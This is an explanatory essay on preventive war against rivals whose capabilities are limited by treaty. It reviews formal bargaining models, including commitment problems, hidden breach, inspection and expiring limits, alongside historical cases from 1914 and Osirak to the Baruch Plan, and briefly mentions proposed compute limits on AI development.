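# Preventive war against a rival whose capabilities are limited by treaty

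## What preventive war is and what a treaty limit changes

A preventive war is one that a state starts to keep another from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the other is imminent. Historians have found this reasoning in decisions for war over nearly three thousand years. States have also tried to manage rising rivals through agreements that limit the size of a navy, the number of missiles or the uses of nuclear material. A limit that works ought to make preventive war unnecessary. More recently, people who worry about very powerful artificial intelligence have proposed similar limits on AI development, some of which include force as a last resort.

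### Prevention and pre-emption

In *Preventive War*, Levy sums up the motive as "better now than later". A government sees a rival gaining on it and expects to lose bargaining power or face a worse war in a few years. It decides to fight while it can still break the rival's strength, more because of this trend than because of the immediate dispute.

Germany in 1914 is a common example. Its leaders believed that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, and its generals feared that by 1917 they could no longer win a war against Russia and France together. In July 1914 they therefore accepted a risk of general war. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND Corporation study, notes that the Germans overestimated how fast the Russian economy was growing. This mistake did not weaken their motive, because the motive for preventive war comes from what leaders perceive, as Levy had argued earlier in *Declining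 Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*.

A pre-emptive attack is a first strike against a rival that the attacker believes is about to attack. In June 1967 Israel expected a coordinated assault by its neighbours, struck first and wrecked their air forces. In Levy's account, pre-emptors do not want the war but think it is coming anyway and want the advantage of the first blow, whereas preventers want a war soon because they fear a later one on worse terms. Clear cases of pre-emption are rare, and *Striking First* treats 1967 as arguably the only unambiguous one in a century.

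A preventive strike is a smaller use of preventive force, aimed at a particular facility or weapon. Examples include Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor at Osirak in 1981 and of a Syrian facility in 2007. Levy thinks the choice to strike depends on how the victim is likely to respond, how much damage the strike will do to the programme, and how soon the victim can rebuild. If rebuilding takes only a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk. The RAND researchers argue that an attacker will generally have to replace the regime as well to remove a state's nuclear threat for good.

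People constantly argue about whether to call an attack preventive or pre-emptive, and some of these disagreements are in good faith. One reason is that motives can be mixed. Late in the July crisis of 1914, several armies also had a pre-emptive motive, because they wanted to move before their enemies did. Levy can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself, so he prefers the term "preventive strategy" and uses "preventive war" as shorthand for a war caused mainly by that motive. Timing can also make the distinction less clear. At Osirak, the danger to Israel was years away, but Israeli leaders thought their chance to remove it was about to disappear, and that kind of urgency is usually associated with pre-emption.

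International law is far more permissive of a truly pre-emptive attack than of a preventive one, so governments have a reason to call their attacks pre-emptive. The Bush administration did so for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Israeli officials did so for the attack on Iran in June 2025. According to the foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, officials and analysts had confused pre-emption, which is uncontroversial, with prevention, which is controversial. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, is more sceptical of the distinction. It argues that academics who criticised the confusion had trouble separating the two themselves, and that much of the distinction amounts to a moral preference. That seems too strong, because whether an enemy is about to attack is a question of fact, even when nobody outside its high command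 can answer it, and the clearest cases of each kind are easy to tell apart.

The distinction matters for treaties because most arms limits concern what a rival will be able to do later. Attacking a state for exceeding such a limit is therefore normally preventive, even if the attacker calls it something else.

### Why a promise of good behaviour is not enough

A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war, even if the weaker state never overtakes the stronger. Levy expects the motive for war to grow with the size and speed of the shift and with the belief that it is permanent. He also singles out limited shifts that carry a state across a threshold, above all the nuclear one. Many shifts do not lead to war. For example, Britain let the United States outgrow it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States let first the Soviet Union and then China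 build nuclear weapons.

Whether a treaty can prevent a shift in power depends on what causes the shift. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher reports that the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro found that shifts large and fast enough to risk war almost always follow from a decision to arm, and seldom from differences in economic growth. Japan and West Germany gained economically on the United States in the 1980s, but it was not alarmed by them as military threats. Iran was gaining nothing economically, yet a decision to build a bomb would have transformed its position. If Debs and Monteiro are right, an agreement could in principle forbid most of the dangerous shifts, since treaties that cap weapons are common, while one that caps a country's growth rate is hard to imagine.

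Even so, it is puzzling that a power shift should lead to war, because war destroys lives and wealth, and there is usually some settlement that would leave both sides better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon attributes this to a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep its promise once it is stronger. Suppose the rising state offers to leave the declining one alone forever. Both would gain if the promise held. But once the rising state has grown, it can demand more, the declining state will have to give way, and no higher authority exists to enforce the old terms. The declining state can foresee this, so the promise is worth little to it today.

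Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept. It need not expect an invasion, and no one involved needs to be greedy, deceived or confused. In his example, again from 1914, Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans if Germany and Austria did not attack. But everyone knew that once Russia was stronger, Austria would have to tolerate a bolder Russian policy, so the promise was not worth proposing.

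Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the large, rapid shifts in power behind preventive war also lie behind pre-emptive attacks and wars over territory, such as the Golan Heights, whose transfer would strengthen whoever received it. This may be part of why preventive war is sometimes hard to distinguish from these other kinds of conflict.

Fearon also noted that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, since it may thereby avoid being attacked. One way to do this is to accept a treaty limit, which is a ceiling on a party's capabilities set by an agreement. The state then promises not to acquire the strength, instead of promising not to exploit it. This is easier to check, because inspectors can count missiles more readily than they can judge intentions. However, the state may later have reasons to break its promise.

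The declining state has other options, such as finding allies or building more arms. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, a state that balances against a rival in these ways has to keep living with the danger, whereas preventive war appeals partly because it offers the hope of ending it. A treaty limit has the same drawback in a milder form, since the rival remains and the declining state depends on the rival's continued compliance.

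### Where limits come from

Every such agreement has a limited party and an enforcing party. The limited party is the state or developer whose capabilities the agreement restricts. The enforcing party is the state or states that might respond, with measures up to war, if the limited party breaks the limit. A breach is any act by the limited party, open or hidden, that the agreement forbids. Who fills the two roles depends mostly on how the limit came about.

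Victors can impose a limit after a defeat, as Rome did on Carthage and the Allies did on Germany. The military clauses of the Treaty of Versailles capped German manpower and weapons, abolished the general staff and conscription, demilitarised the Rhineland, cut the navy and prohibited an air force, according to the summary that heads Harvard Law School Library's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919). The principal Allied powers appointed Inter-Allied Commissions of Control to check compliance. Holders of war material in Germany were uncooperative from the outset, according to a note in the State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*. The victors also decided how to respond to a breach, so the same governments wrote the limit, inspected compliance and chose whether to enforce it.

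Rivals who have not fought, or whose war is long over, can instead negotiate a limit that binds them both. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleships and aircraft carriers of five naval powers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Under such a treaty, each state is both a limited party and an enforcing party, and the states monitor one another. The 1987 treaty let each side send inspectors to the other's bases, but the 1922 treaty provided for no inspectors, and Italy understated the weight of its ships. States usually respond to a breach by leaving the agreement and rearming, as the United States did in 2019 when it withdrew from the 1987 treaty, citing a Russian violation. This is the least one-sided of the arrangements because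 neither side is helpless if the deal collapses.

A state can also accept a limit by joining a general treaty. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them and submit to safeguards, which are the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. The treaty text quoted by the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace makes this the exclusive purpose of safeguards, and each state negotiates its own agreement with the agency. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports more than 3,000 verification activities in the field that year, in a system covering 190 states. The agency could draw conclusions for 175 of them.

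The agency can inspect but has no military force. If it finds a breach, its board can report the state to the United Nations Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. The treaty does not give one member a right to attack another. In practice, the state that was most afraid has sometimes enforced the limits itself, without the Council's authorisation. That state need not even belong to the treaty. Israel, which bombed Osirak, has never joined.

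In real cases, a state may be bound by more than one kind of limit. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council imposed disarmament terms on it in addition to its existing treaty duties. Iran also had existing duties when it agreed to a deal with six powers in 2015.

### Time to cheat and time to act

Verification covers the inspections, measurements and intelligence that others use to judge compliance. It matters to the preventive motive because it replaces part of a forecast with a measurement. The RAND researchers observe that an attacker contemplating preventive war has to forecast a rival's future capabilities and intentions, and such forecasts are often poor, as Germany's was in 1914. Inspectors can measure how much enriched uranium the rival has this month, but the enforcing party still has to forecast what the rival will want in ten years.

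The value of a treaty limit depends on two lengths of time. Breakout time is how long the limited party needs to gain the forbidden capability once it starts to breach the treaty. The response window is the time left to act after others detect the breach and before it succeeds. Suppose a weapon would need twelve months of forbidden work and inspectors would notice after three. The response window is nine months, long enough for warnings, sanctions and perhaps a new negotiation. If the inspectors need eleven months, one month remains, and the enforcing party must choose quickly between force and acceptance. If they need thirteen, there is no response window because the weapon is finished before they detect the breach.

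An agreement can protect the enforcing party by lengthening breakout time (for instance, by removing equipment) or by speeding up detection. Either change weakens the argument for striking early, because waiting is less risky.

A state that has given up weapons under a treaty cannot be sure that compliance will spare it from attack. This assurance problem is close to a commitment problem in reverse, because the *enforcing* party is now the one whose promise of restraint may not hold. The literature on preventive war tends to neglect the limited party's position, and Levy complains that most case studies look at the attacker and pass over how the rising state saw things. The RAND researchers expected American preventive attacks to frighten some states out of seeking nuclear weapons and to convince others that they needed them all the more. In 2006 this was largely a forecast, though they could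 point out that after the invasion of Iraq, Iran had been less inclined than Libya to give up its nuclear programme.

### The question, and the evidence on it

If a treaty limit holds, the feared power shift does not happen and the reason for a preventive war should disappear. Yet Rome destroyed Carthage, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. All three victims had lived under limits. Why did the limits fail to protect them? There are four candidate answers, and more than one may apply to the same war:

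1. The breach is hidden: the limited party is secretly exceeding the limit, or the enforcing party cannot rule it out.
2. The limit expires or is abandoned, so the power shift is only postponed.
3. The enforcing party wants more than compliance, such as a different government or the end of its rival as a power.
4. The limit leaves its subject too weak to deter an attack that the enforcing party would otherwise have thought too costly.

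Formal models can show whether each answer is coherent. They start from assumptions about what governments want and know, then derive when war would be rational. This shows which assumption has to fail before a party limited by treaty is attacked, but not how often that assumption fails in practice.

Case histories show what reasons leaders gave, in public and in private, and the order of events, but they are weaker evidence of cause. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that if rational states fight because of uncertainty, explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a particular coin toss came up heads. The warning is fair, but a history can still rule out an explanation, for instance by showing that the attacker knew its rival was keeping to the limit.

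Statistical studies look for patterns across many disputes and depend on measuring power properly. Levy doubts that the usual indices do this. They track things like armies, economies and populations, but miss sudden steps such as the completion of the Trans-Siberian railway, which alarmed Japan before it attacked Russia in 1904, or the Iraqi nuclear programme. Many treaties try to control such steps. Experiments avoid the measurement problem by presenting people with invented crises and varying one detail at a time, but they study only opinions about hypothetical wars. Legal and moral argument addresses whether an attack would be permissible, and bears only indirectly on whether it will happen.

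The evidence is thinner for AI. Proposed limits mostly apply to compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. No treaty yet caps any country's supply of compute, so the arguments rely on theory and on analogy with nuclear weapons. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's account directly and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The post calls this war pre-emptive, but most scholars of the subject would call it preventive because the danger described comes from a future shift in power.

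## Models of war over a shift in power, and the effect of a limit

Fearon's account of preventive war depends on the declining state comparing what it can expect from fighting now with the best peace its rival could still offer. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, set out a version of this comparison short enough to work by hand. He then asked what happens if the two states can bargain over power itself, as they do when they negotiate a treaty limit.

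### The condition for war

Two states, a rising state A and a declining state B, share a territory of size 1 for two periods. In each period A proposes a division of the territory, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war holds the whole territory until the end of the second period, and each side suffers a one-off loss from fighting, which for B is c. A would win a war in period 1 with probability p(1), and in period 2 with the higher probability p(2). B's discount factor, d, measures how much B values the future. If d = 0.9, B values a gain next period at nine-tenths of the same gain today. Both states know all these numbers, so ignorance cannot cause a war.

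The way to solve the model is to start from the end. In period 2, B could fight and expect 1 − p(2) − c, so A offers it exactly that much. In period 1, the most A can offer is the entire territory, which is worth 1. The best peace available to B is therefore worth

1 + d(1 − p(2) − c).

If B attacks in period 1, it wins the territory for both periods with probability 1 − p(1), which is worth

(1 + d)(1 − p(1)) − c.

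B attacks if the second amount is larger than the first. Rearranging gives Chadefaux's condition for war:

p(2) > p(1)(1 + d)/d + c(1 − d)/d.

To illustrate the commitment problem, suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.3 now and will be 0.7 later, that war reduces B's payoff by 0.1, and that B values both periods equally (d = 1). Attacking now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to B, while the best peace is worth 1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2. B therefore attacks, even if A offers it all the territory in the first period.

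Now suppose a treaty limits A's later chance of winning to 0.5. Attacking is still worth 1.3 to B, because the limit doesn't affect a war fought today. But the best peace is now worth 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, so B no longer has a reason to attack.

| A's chance of winning in period 2 | Best peace for B | Attacking now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (no limit) | 1.2 | 1.3 | War |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | B is indifferent |
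| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | Peace |
| 0.3 (no growth) | 1.6 | 1.3 | Peace |

At d = 1 the condition reduces to p(2) > 2p(1), so the two states can avoid war as long as A's chance of winning at most doubles. In the example, the limit can let A grow but has to keep its chance of winning from rising above 0.6.

Under the doubling rule, weaker states can gain less before they risk a preventive attack. A state that already has an even chance of winning cannot more than double it, so in this model nobody attacks it preventively when d = 1. A state with a 5% chance is in danger as soon as it can expect to pass 10%. If this carries over to real cases, a recently defeated country can recover very little before its neighbours have a reason to attack.

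Governments fight preventive wars when they care a lot about the future, so the ceiling also depends on B's patience. At d = 0.9 the ceiling in the example rises slightly, to about 0.64. At d = 0.5 it reaches 1, so B never attacks, however strong A will become.

The "best peace" in the table is only the most A could offer. With a limit of 0.5, A can keep a tenth of the territory in period 1 and six-tenths in period 2. B then gets 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, the same as it could get by fighting, and A gets 0.7. If A's cost of war is also 0.1, a war would give A only 0.5. So the limited party is the one that gains here, and it has good reason to propose the limit itself.

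### How far to trust the numbers

Both that split of the gains and the condition for war depend on who makes the offers. If B made them in the same example, it could keep 0.4 of the territory in period 2 even with no limit, because A would accept 0.6 to avoid the cost of fighting. Peace would then be worth 1.4 to B, and there would be no war. The assumption that A makes every offer also explains why c drops out of the condition at d = 1, because B bears the cost of war either by fighting now or through the poor terms A can impose later.

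The number of periods matters at least as much. Powell restates Fearon's model with no last period. A's chance of winning rises once, between the first and second periods, and then stays there. War destroys a fraction L of everything in dispute. A sufficiently patient declining state attacks if the rise is larger than L/(1 − L). If war destroys a tenth of the value, a rise of about 11 percentage points is enough, so if A's chance of winning starts at 0.3, a limit has to hold it to about 0.41 to prevent an attack.

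This is much tighter than 0.6, and in Powell's version the declining state makes the offers. In two periods, A can compensate B for one bad period with one very good one, but over an endless future one good period does little to offset a permanent loss. The amount war destroys now matters too. If it destroyed a quarter of the value, the permissible rise would be 33 points.

Powell's more general condition is that bargaining fails when power shifts in a single period by more than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. A safe treaty ceiling therefore depends on how destructive the war would be and how long the parties expect to live with the result, and cannot be determined from the limited party's arsenal alone.

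### Bargaining over power itself

In the model so far, A's growth is a given. Chadefaux objected that this assumption is odd because governments routinely negotiate over the sources of their power. He therefore added a stock of military resources to the model. Each state's share of these resources determines its chance of winning in the next period, and A's offers now cover both territory and resources.

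His Proposition 2 is that every equilibrium of this game is peaceful, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. (An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies that neither state would want to depart from at any stage, which rules out threats and promises that a state would not carry out.) He proves this by finding an offer that both states prefer to war. A proposes to leave the distribution of resources as it is today and to take a share of the territory equal to its present chance of winning.

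In the running example, A takes 0.3 of the territory now, and its later chance of winning stays at 0.3. B gets 0.7 in period 1 and 0.6 in period 2, a total of 1.3, which is what it could expect from war. A gets 0.3 and then 0.4, a total of 0.7, compared with 0.5 from war. Since B has no reason to refuse this offer and A prefers it to war, A never makes an offer that would lead to war. Chadefaux concluded that a power shift between two states is not enough by itself to explain war. Something must also keep them from bargaining over the shift or make such bargaining too burdensome.

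He found plenty of cases in which governments bargained in this way or held back without being asked. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the French fleet at about two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. At Washington in 1922, the United States, whose shipbuilding had alarmed Britain, agreed to scrap 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put French and German coal and steel under a common authority while leaving Germany's economy free to grow. The authority could fine violators but had no force of its own. Its monitoring would still have given early warning of rearmament and made it hard to pass off a sustained violation as an accident.

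These cases show that the bargaining happens, but not that it prevented wars. Britain and the United States might not have fought in the 1920s even without it. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister ordered his troops ten kilometres back from the German border, but the war still began within days. Chadefaux replies that successful restraint tends to leave no record, because states that expect weapons to cause trouble don't build them. That is plausible, but it makes his argument hard to test against history.

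Proposition 2 also assumes that once A has given up resources in period 1, it cannot get them back before period 2, and that B can see that it hasn't. Scrapping a battleship nearly satisfies this assumption, but a promise not to enrich uranium fits it less well, because the limited party keeps its scientists and perhaps its equipment, and the enforcing party may be uncertain whether the limited party is complying.

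### When the bargaining fails

Chadefaux derived several exceptions that hold even when both sides are fully informed. One is that some capabilities, such as officers' experience or engineers' knowledge, are hard to hand over. He thought this less serious than it looks, because such assets mostly multiply the value of material ones. An army with excellent morale but no weapons poses little threat, so in principle a limit on weapons can offset any amount of skill.

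He was more worried about capabilities that come in lumps, like a first nuclear weapon. Suppose that B would tolerate at most half a bomb's worth of extra power. A can't build half a bomb. It can either keep the option to build one, which is too much for B, or give up so much that B could exploit its weakness later. In the second case A, rather than B, needs a promise of restraint, which is the assurance problem.

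Another difficulty arises when the sources of power are also the things that people want for themselves, such as land or economic growth. China, in Chadefaux's example, may not be willing to grow more slowly just to reassure its neighbours. A later paper by Fearon, which Powell reviews, had suggested that this needn't cause war. If the states bargain over territory that also affects who would win, the stronger can demand a little at a time, and the weaker always prefers conceding a little to fighting. Two things can break this result:

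- *The states value the future differently.* The declining state wants a large share now, to make up for its weakness later. A rising state that cares about the future can afford to concede this, because it expects to recover the loss. One that mostly cares about the present will refuse, and Chadefaux proved that there may then be no division that both prefer to war. He guessed that the most dangerous pair would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, on the theory that autocrats are more patient, but admitted that nobody can observe discount rates directly.

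- *A small concession changes the balance a lot.* The territory might include a mountain pass, for instance. Powell showed that the size of jump needed for war depends on who has the bargaining power. If the dissatisfied state makes the offers, any jump can cause war between sufficiently patient states. If its opponent makes them, the jump has to exceed L/(1 − L), the same 11 points as before when war destroys a tenth of the value.

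A state that disarms to satisfy one neighbour also becomes weaker against the others, which is a more familiar problem. In Chadefaux's three-player model, a rising state lies between two neighbours and must make concessions to the first, which is declining, before it bargains with the second. Suppose the concessions would leave the second neighbour with an 80% chance of beating the middle state. If the middle state fights the first neighbour instead, it has a 60% chance of winning and absorbing that neighbour's land, which would reduce the second neighbour's chance to 20%. If it loses, the second neighbour's chance would be 90%. Fighting leaves the second neighbour with a 48% chance on average, so the middle state prefers to fight unless the combined costs of the war exceed 0.32 of the value of a territory. The model leaves out alliances, which might protect a state that disarms.

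Domestic politics can also prevent the bargain. In 1930 an assailant shot the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed the London naval agreement that year over the objections of the army and the nationalist right. Even when a leader survives a concession, his successor may undo it, and a declining state will take this into account. Powell adds a mechanism that a limit on the rival can't affect. If winning a war would help the ruling faction stay in office, that faction may prefer war to a settlement that would leave the country richer, because the opposition can't credibly promise to compensate the faction once it has lost power.

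Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a successful war ends that expense. If the states are very patient and war would destroy less than the two sides spend on arms, at least one of them will prefer to attack. President Eisenhower expressed a similar worry in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, writing that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

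A treaty that caps both sides' forces weakens the motive to fight a war to avoid the expense of staying armed, since each side can spend less. A limit on one side alone may not weaken it, because the enforcing party still has to pay for inspections and keep an army ready to punish a breach, perhaps for decades. It might decide that war would be cheaper, even though the limited party has fully complied.

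### Limits that slow growth or expire

A treaty that only slows a state's rise may not prevent war. Powell emphasised large, rapid shifts in power as a condition for war, but Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) that slow shifts can also cause war if they last long enough.

A numerical example in Powell's setting shows why. Suppose that war destroys a tenth of the territory's value, that both states discount the future by 2% a year, and that A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7 at four percentage points a year. No single year's growth is enough to cause war, but B can look ahead ten years. Attacking now gives B 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the territory's total value over all time. If A instead offers B everything for the next ten years, the offer is worth only about 0.49 to B, because A will afterward be able to insist on at least what it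 could win by fighting. A lasting peace is therefore impossible, although war need not come in the first year.

If a treaty slows A's growth to two points a year, A reaches 0.7 after twenty years instead of ten. The same calculation then gives B about 0.58, still less than it would get by attacking. At one point a year, B gets about 0.72, more than it would get by attacking. Slowing a rival's growth can therefore remove this obstacle to peace, but the reduction may have to be drastic, because a patient government cares where its rival will end up as well as how quickly it gets there.

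If a treaty limit has an expiry date, the danger of preventive war is greatest just before that date. Suppose a treaty freezes A at 0.3 for ten years and then lets it jump to 0.7. If B makes the offers, it can keep 0.73 of the territory in each year of the freeze, against an expected 0.63 from war. B therefore has no reason to attack early, but it has a strong reason to attack just before the limit expires, unless the two can agree on an extension. A limit that becomes less effective as technology advances would have a similar effect, even if the treaty set no expiry date.

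### Why a rival would accept a limit

In Chadefaux's model, the rising state is willing to limit itself because the alternative is war. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, studied the case where the other side isn't currently able or willing to attack. Developing a result he had published in 2015, he found that a state will refuse to suspend a weapons programme if preventive war is not a credible threat today but will become one later.

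Suppose A gets 0.3 of the territory each year without a new weapon and would get 0.5 with it, starting next year. Building it costs 0.1. B can't credibly threaten to attack until next year. Over this year and the next ten, A gets 0.3 − 0.1 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.2 if it builds now.

B would like to compensate A for not building. If B gave A 0.495 in each of the ten later years, both would do slightly better than if A built the weapon, because they would save the cost of building it. But next year B will be able to stop A by threatening war, so it will no longer need to compensate A, and A will again get only 0.3 a year. Even if B handed over the entire territory this year, A would end up with only 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4, so A builds the weapon this year, while it still can.

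This is a commitment problem on the enforcing party's side. B makes concessions because A is able to build, and A will lose that ability if it waits. If attack will never be credible, A keeps its bargaining power and the two can reach an agreement in which B makes concessions every year, because A could start building in any year. If attack is already credible, B can deter A from building with few concessions. If attack is not yet credible but will become so, A arms and there is no war, because B can't credibly attack until A has already armed.

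### The Soviet Union, 1945–49

Spaniel applied his argument to the Soviet bomb. He argued that after 1945 the United States was too exhausted by war to credibly threaten another one, but that Moscow worried this would change and built nuclear weapons in the meantime.

The American position fits the first half of this well. The United States had 9 nuclear weapons in 1946 and 50 in 1948, and it lacked good information about targets in the Soviet Union. By 1949 it had 170. A Soviet planner could reasonably have expected the threat to grow. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and after that a preventive attack was much more dangerous.

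Meanwhile, the United States had proposed a limit. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. He insisted on swift punishment for violators, with no veto for the permanent members of the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed instead to ban and destroy the weapons first, and wanted to keep the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach at the end of that year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

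Removing the veto would have made punishment lawful but no easier, because punishing the Soviet Union for a serious breach would still have meant a world war. The plan also required the Soviet Union to open up its country and give up its route to the bomb while the United States still had a monopoly. Stalin could find these terms unattractive without foreseeing any change in American resolve.

Some prominent people in the West wanted to threaten war, or were said to. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in 1946 that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control even at the risk of war, and he expected it to give way. In a private letter of 1948 he went further, judging that a war would be worth fighting even if the Russians overran Western Europe first. Later that year newspapers reported that he had called for an immediate attack. He denied it in a letter to *The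 Times*, saying he wanted the democracies to be ready to use force and to make this clear to Moscow. In a BBC interview in 1959 he agreed that he had favoured preventive war, in the sense that he had wanted great pressure on the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan and had thought war might be necessary if it kept refusing. The usual claim that Russell wanted to bomb Russia therefore oversimplifies his position, as does the defence that he only ever wanted to bluff.

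The evidence that the mathematician John von Neumann favored preventive war is weaker. The famous remark asking why the bombing should wait until tomorrow when it could begin today comes from Clay Blair's obituary of him in *Life* magazine in 1957, which dates it to 1950, after the Soviet test. In a 1951 letter to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, von Neumann predicted that the rivalry would very probably end in total war and urged the fastest possible armament. The letter is consistent with the remark, but he could have expected a war and wanted to arm for it without wanting to start it.

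These statements cannot explain why the Soviet Union began its crash programme, because Stalin set up the committee in charge of it on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch spoke. At most, the statements show that it would not have been absurd for him to fear a future attack.

Spaniel's explanation therefore fits the order of events, but so does the simpler one that Stalin wanted the bomb because the United States had it and would have built it under almost any terms. To tell them apart, one would want a case where Moscow turned down a generous American offer because it didn't believe the payments would last, but the United States never made such an offer.

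## Models of hidden breach, inspection and broken promises

In Chadefaux's model, the declining state can see whether its rival has kept to a limit, but real governments often have to guess. In the running example with a limit of 0.5, peace is worth 1.4 to the enforcing party if the limited party is complying and 1.2 if the limited party is secretly on its way to 0.7. Attacking now is worth 1.3 in both cases. If the enforcing party puts the chance of a breach at q, it expects 1.4 − 0.2q from peace, so it prefers to attack once q exceeds 0.5.

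A tighter limit lets the enforcing party tolerate more suspicion before an attack pays. If the treaty holds the limited party at 0.3, peace is worth 1.6 − 0.4q, and an attack pays only if q exceeds 0.75. But the tighter limit also gives the enforcing party more reason to suspect cheating, because a secret rise to 0.7 now adds 40 points to the limited party's chance of winning instead of 20.

Both thresholds assume that the limited party hands over the whole territory in the first period. If it offers only the minimum, so that peace under the 0.5 limit is worth 1.3, any suspicion makes the enforcing party prefer war. A suspected party therefore has to offer better terms than a trusted one, even if it has kept to the limit. At q = 0.25, it has to concede an extra 0.05 of the territory.

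### Hidden arming and mistaken war

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, explained how this suspicion can lead to war. In their two-period game, the limited party chooses whether to pay a cost k for a capability that it will have in the second period. If it pays, the enforcing party detects this with probability s. The enforcing party then either attacks or offers a division of whatever is in dispute.

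Let m be the amount that the capability would add to the limited party's payoff from a war, discounted because it arrives later, and let w be the value that a war would destroy. Any one of the following conditions is enough for peace:

- m ≤ k. Arming costs more than it brings, so the limited party doesn't arm.
- m ≤ w. The enforcing party would rather live with an armed rival than fight, so it doesn't attack.
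- (1 − s)m ≤ k. Intelligence is good enough that secret arming is a bad gamble.

Suppose m = 0.4, k = 0.1 and w = 0.2. The limited party is tempted to arm, and the enforcing party would fight to stop it, so peace depends on how reliably the enforcing party can detect arming. A detection rate of at least 75% is enough to prevent both arming and war.

Suppose the detection rate is only 60%. If the enforcing party never attacked without evidence, the limited party would arm, because its expected gain of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 exceeds the cost of 0.1. But if the limited party always armed, the enforcing party would attack even without evidence, and arming would waste money. In equilibrium, each side therefore has to be unpredictable. With these numbers, the limited party arms about 71% of the time. When the enforcing party detects nothing, it thinks a breach is as likely as not, and it attacks 37.5%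 of the time. Overall, the chance that it attacks a state that has kept to the limit is about 11%.

This mistaken war can happen just because the limited party can't predict whether the rival government will tolerate the risk. It doesn't require anyone to be irrational, misread the evidence or choose at random.

A more patient government is harder to deter from arming secretly. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) note in *Causes of War*, a survey of formal models, that when the game has no last period, a new weapon keeps bringing benefits while its cost stays the same. Suppose the benefit is 0.4 a year forever, starting next year. A government that values next year half as much as this year values the whole stream at 0.4, so a 75% chance of detection still deters it. One that values next year nine-tenths as much as this year values the stream at 3.6, so deterring it requires about a 97% chance of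 detection.

### A programme that advances in stages

Nuclear programmes take years, and an observer's estimate of their progress changes during that time. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe modelled a programme that must pass through an early stage before it can produce a weapon. The enforcing party occasionally learns which stage the programme has reached, and otherwise has to judge its progress from the lack of new information.

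Suppose that the programme has a 20% chance each year of entering its final stage, and from then on a 10% chance each year of producing a weapon. By Bas and Coe's formula, after one year without news the enforcing party should put the chance that the programme is in its final stage at 18%. This rises to 43% after three years, 59% after five and 80% after ten. If the enforcing party attacks once its estimate reaches 50%, it will do so in the fourth year, even if the programme never got past the early stage.

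Suspicion can level off short of certainty. In the model a finished weapon is visible at once, so each year without one is also some evidence that the final stage hasn't begun. If we reverse the figures, with a 10% chance of entering the final stage and a 20% chance of then finishing, the estimated probability that the rival is in the final stage never rises above 44%.

When inspectors confirm that a programme is still in its early stage, suspicion falls to zero and then starts to build again. Expelling them is dangerous even if nothing else changes, because suspicion then keeps building.

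If the enforcing party attacks only on firm evidence, a programme in its final stage has to complete the weapon before it is detected. If λ is the yearly chance of completion and σ is the yearly chance of detection, the weapon comes first with probability λ/(λ + σ − λσ). With λ at 10%, that probability is 36% when σ is 20% and 18% when σ is 50%.

Bas and Coe found that better intelligence can encourage proliferation, probably because it allows an enforcing party to wait before attacking. If that party used to attack programmes as soon as they began, for fear of losing track of them, better monitoring makes it safer for a rival to start one. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, which summarises the paper, extends the warning to sabotage and missile defence. These effects are possibilities within a model, and how often they occur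 depends on what the enforcing party would otherwise have done.

In *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018), Bas and Coe found that the two sides can agree to stop a programme only if they would otherwise face damaging conflict. A deal is most likely early, while the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the enforcing party thinks the programme is close to succeeding. An early deal relies on the threat of sanctions, while a late one relies on the threat of immediate conflict but has to give the limited party more. Between these stages, the programme is presumably advanced enough to be worth continuing but not advanced enough to make the threat of immediate conflict believable.

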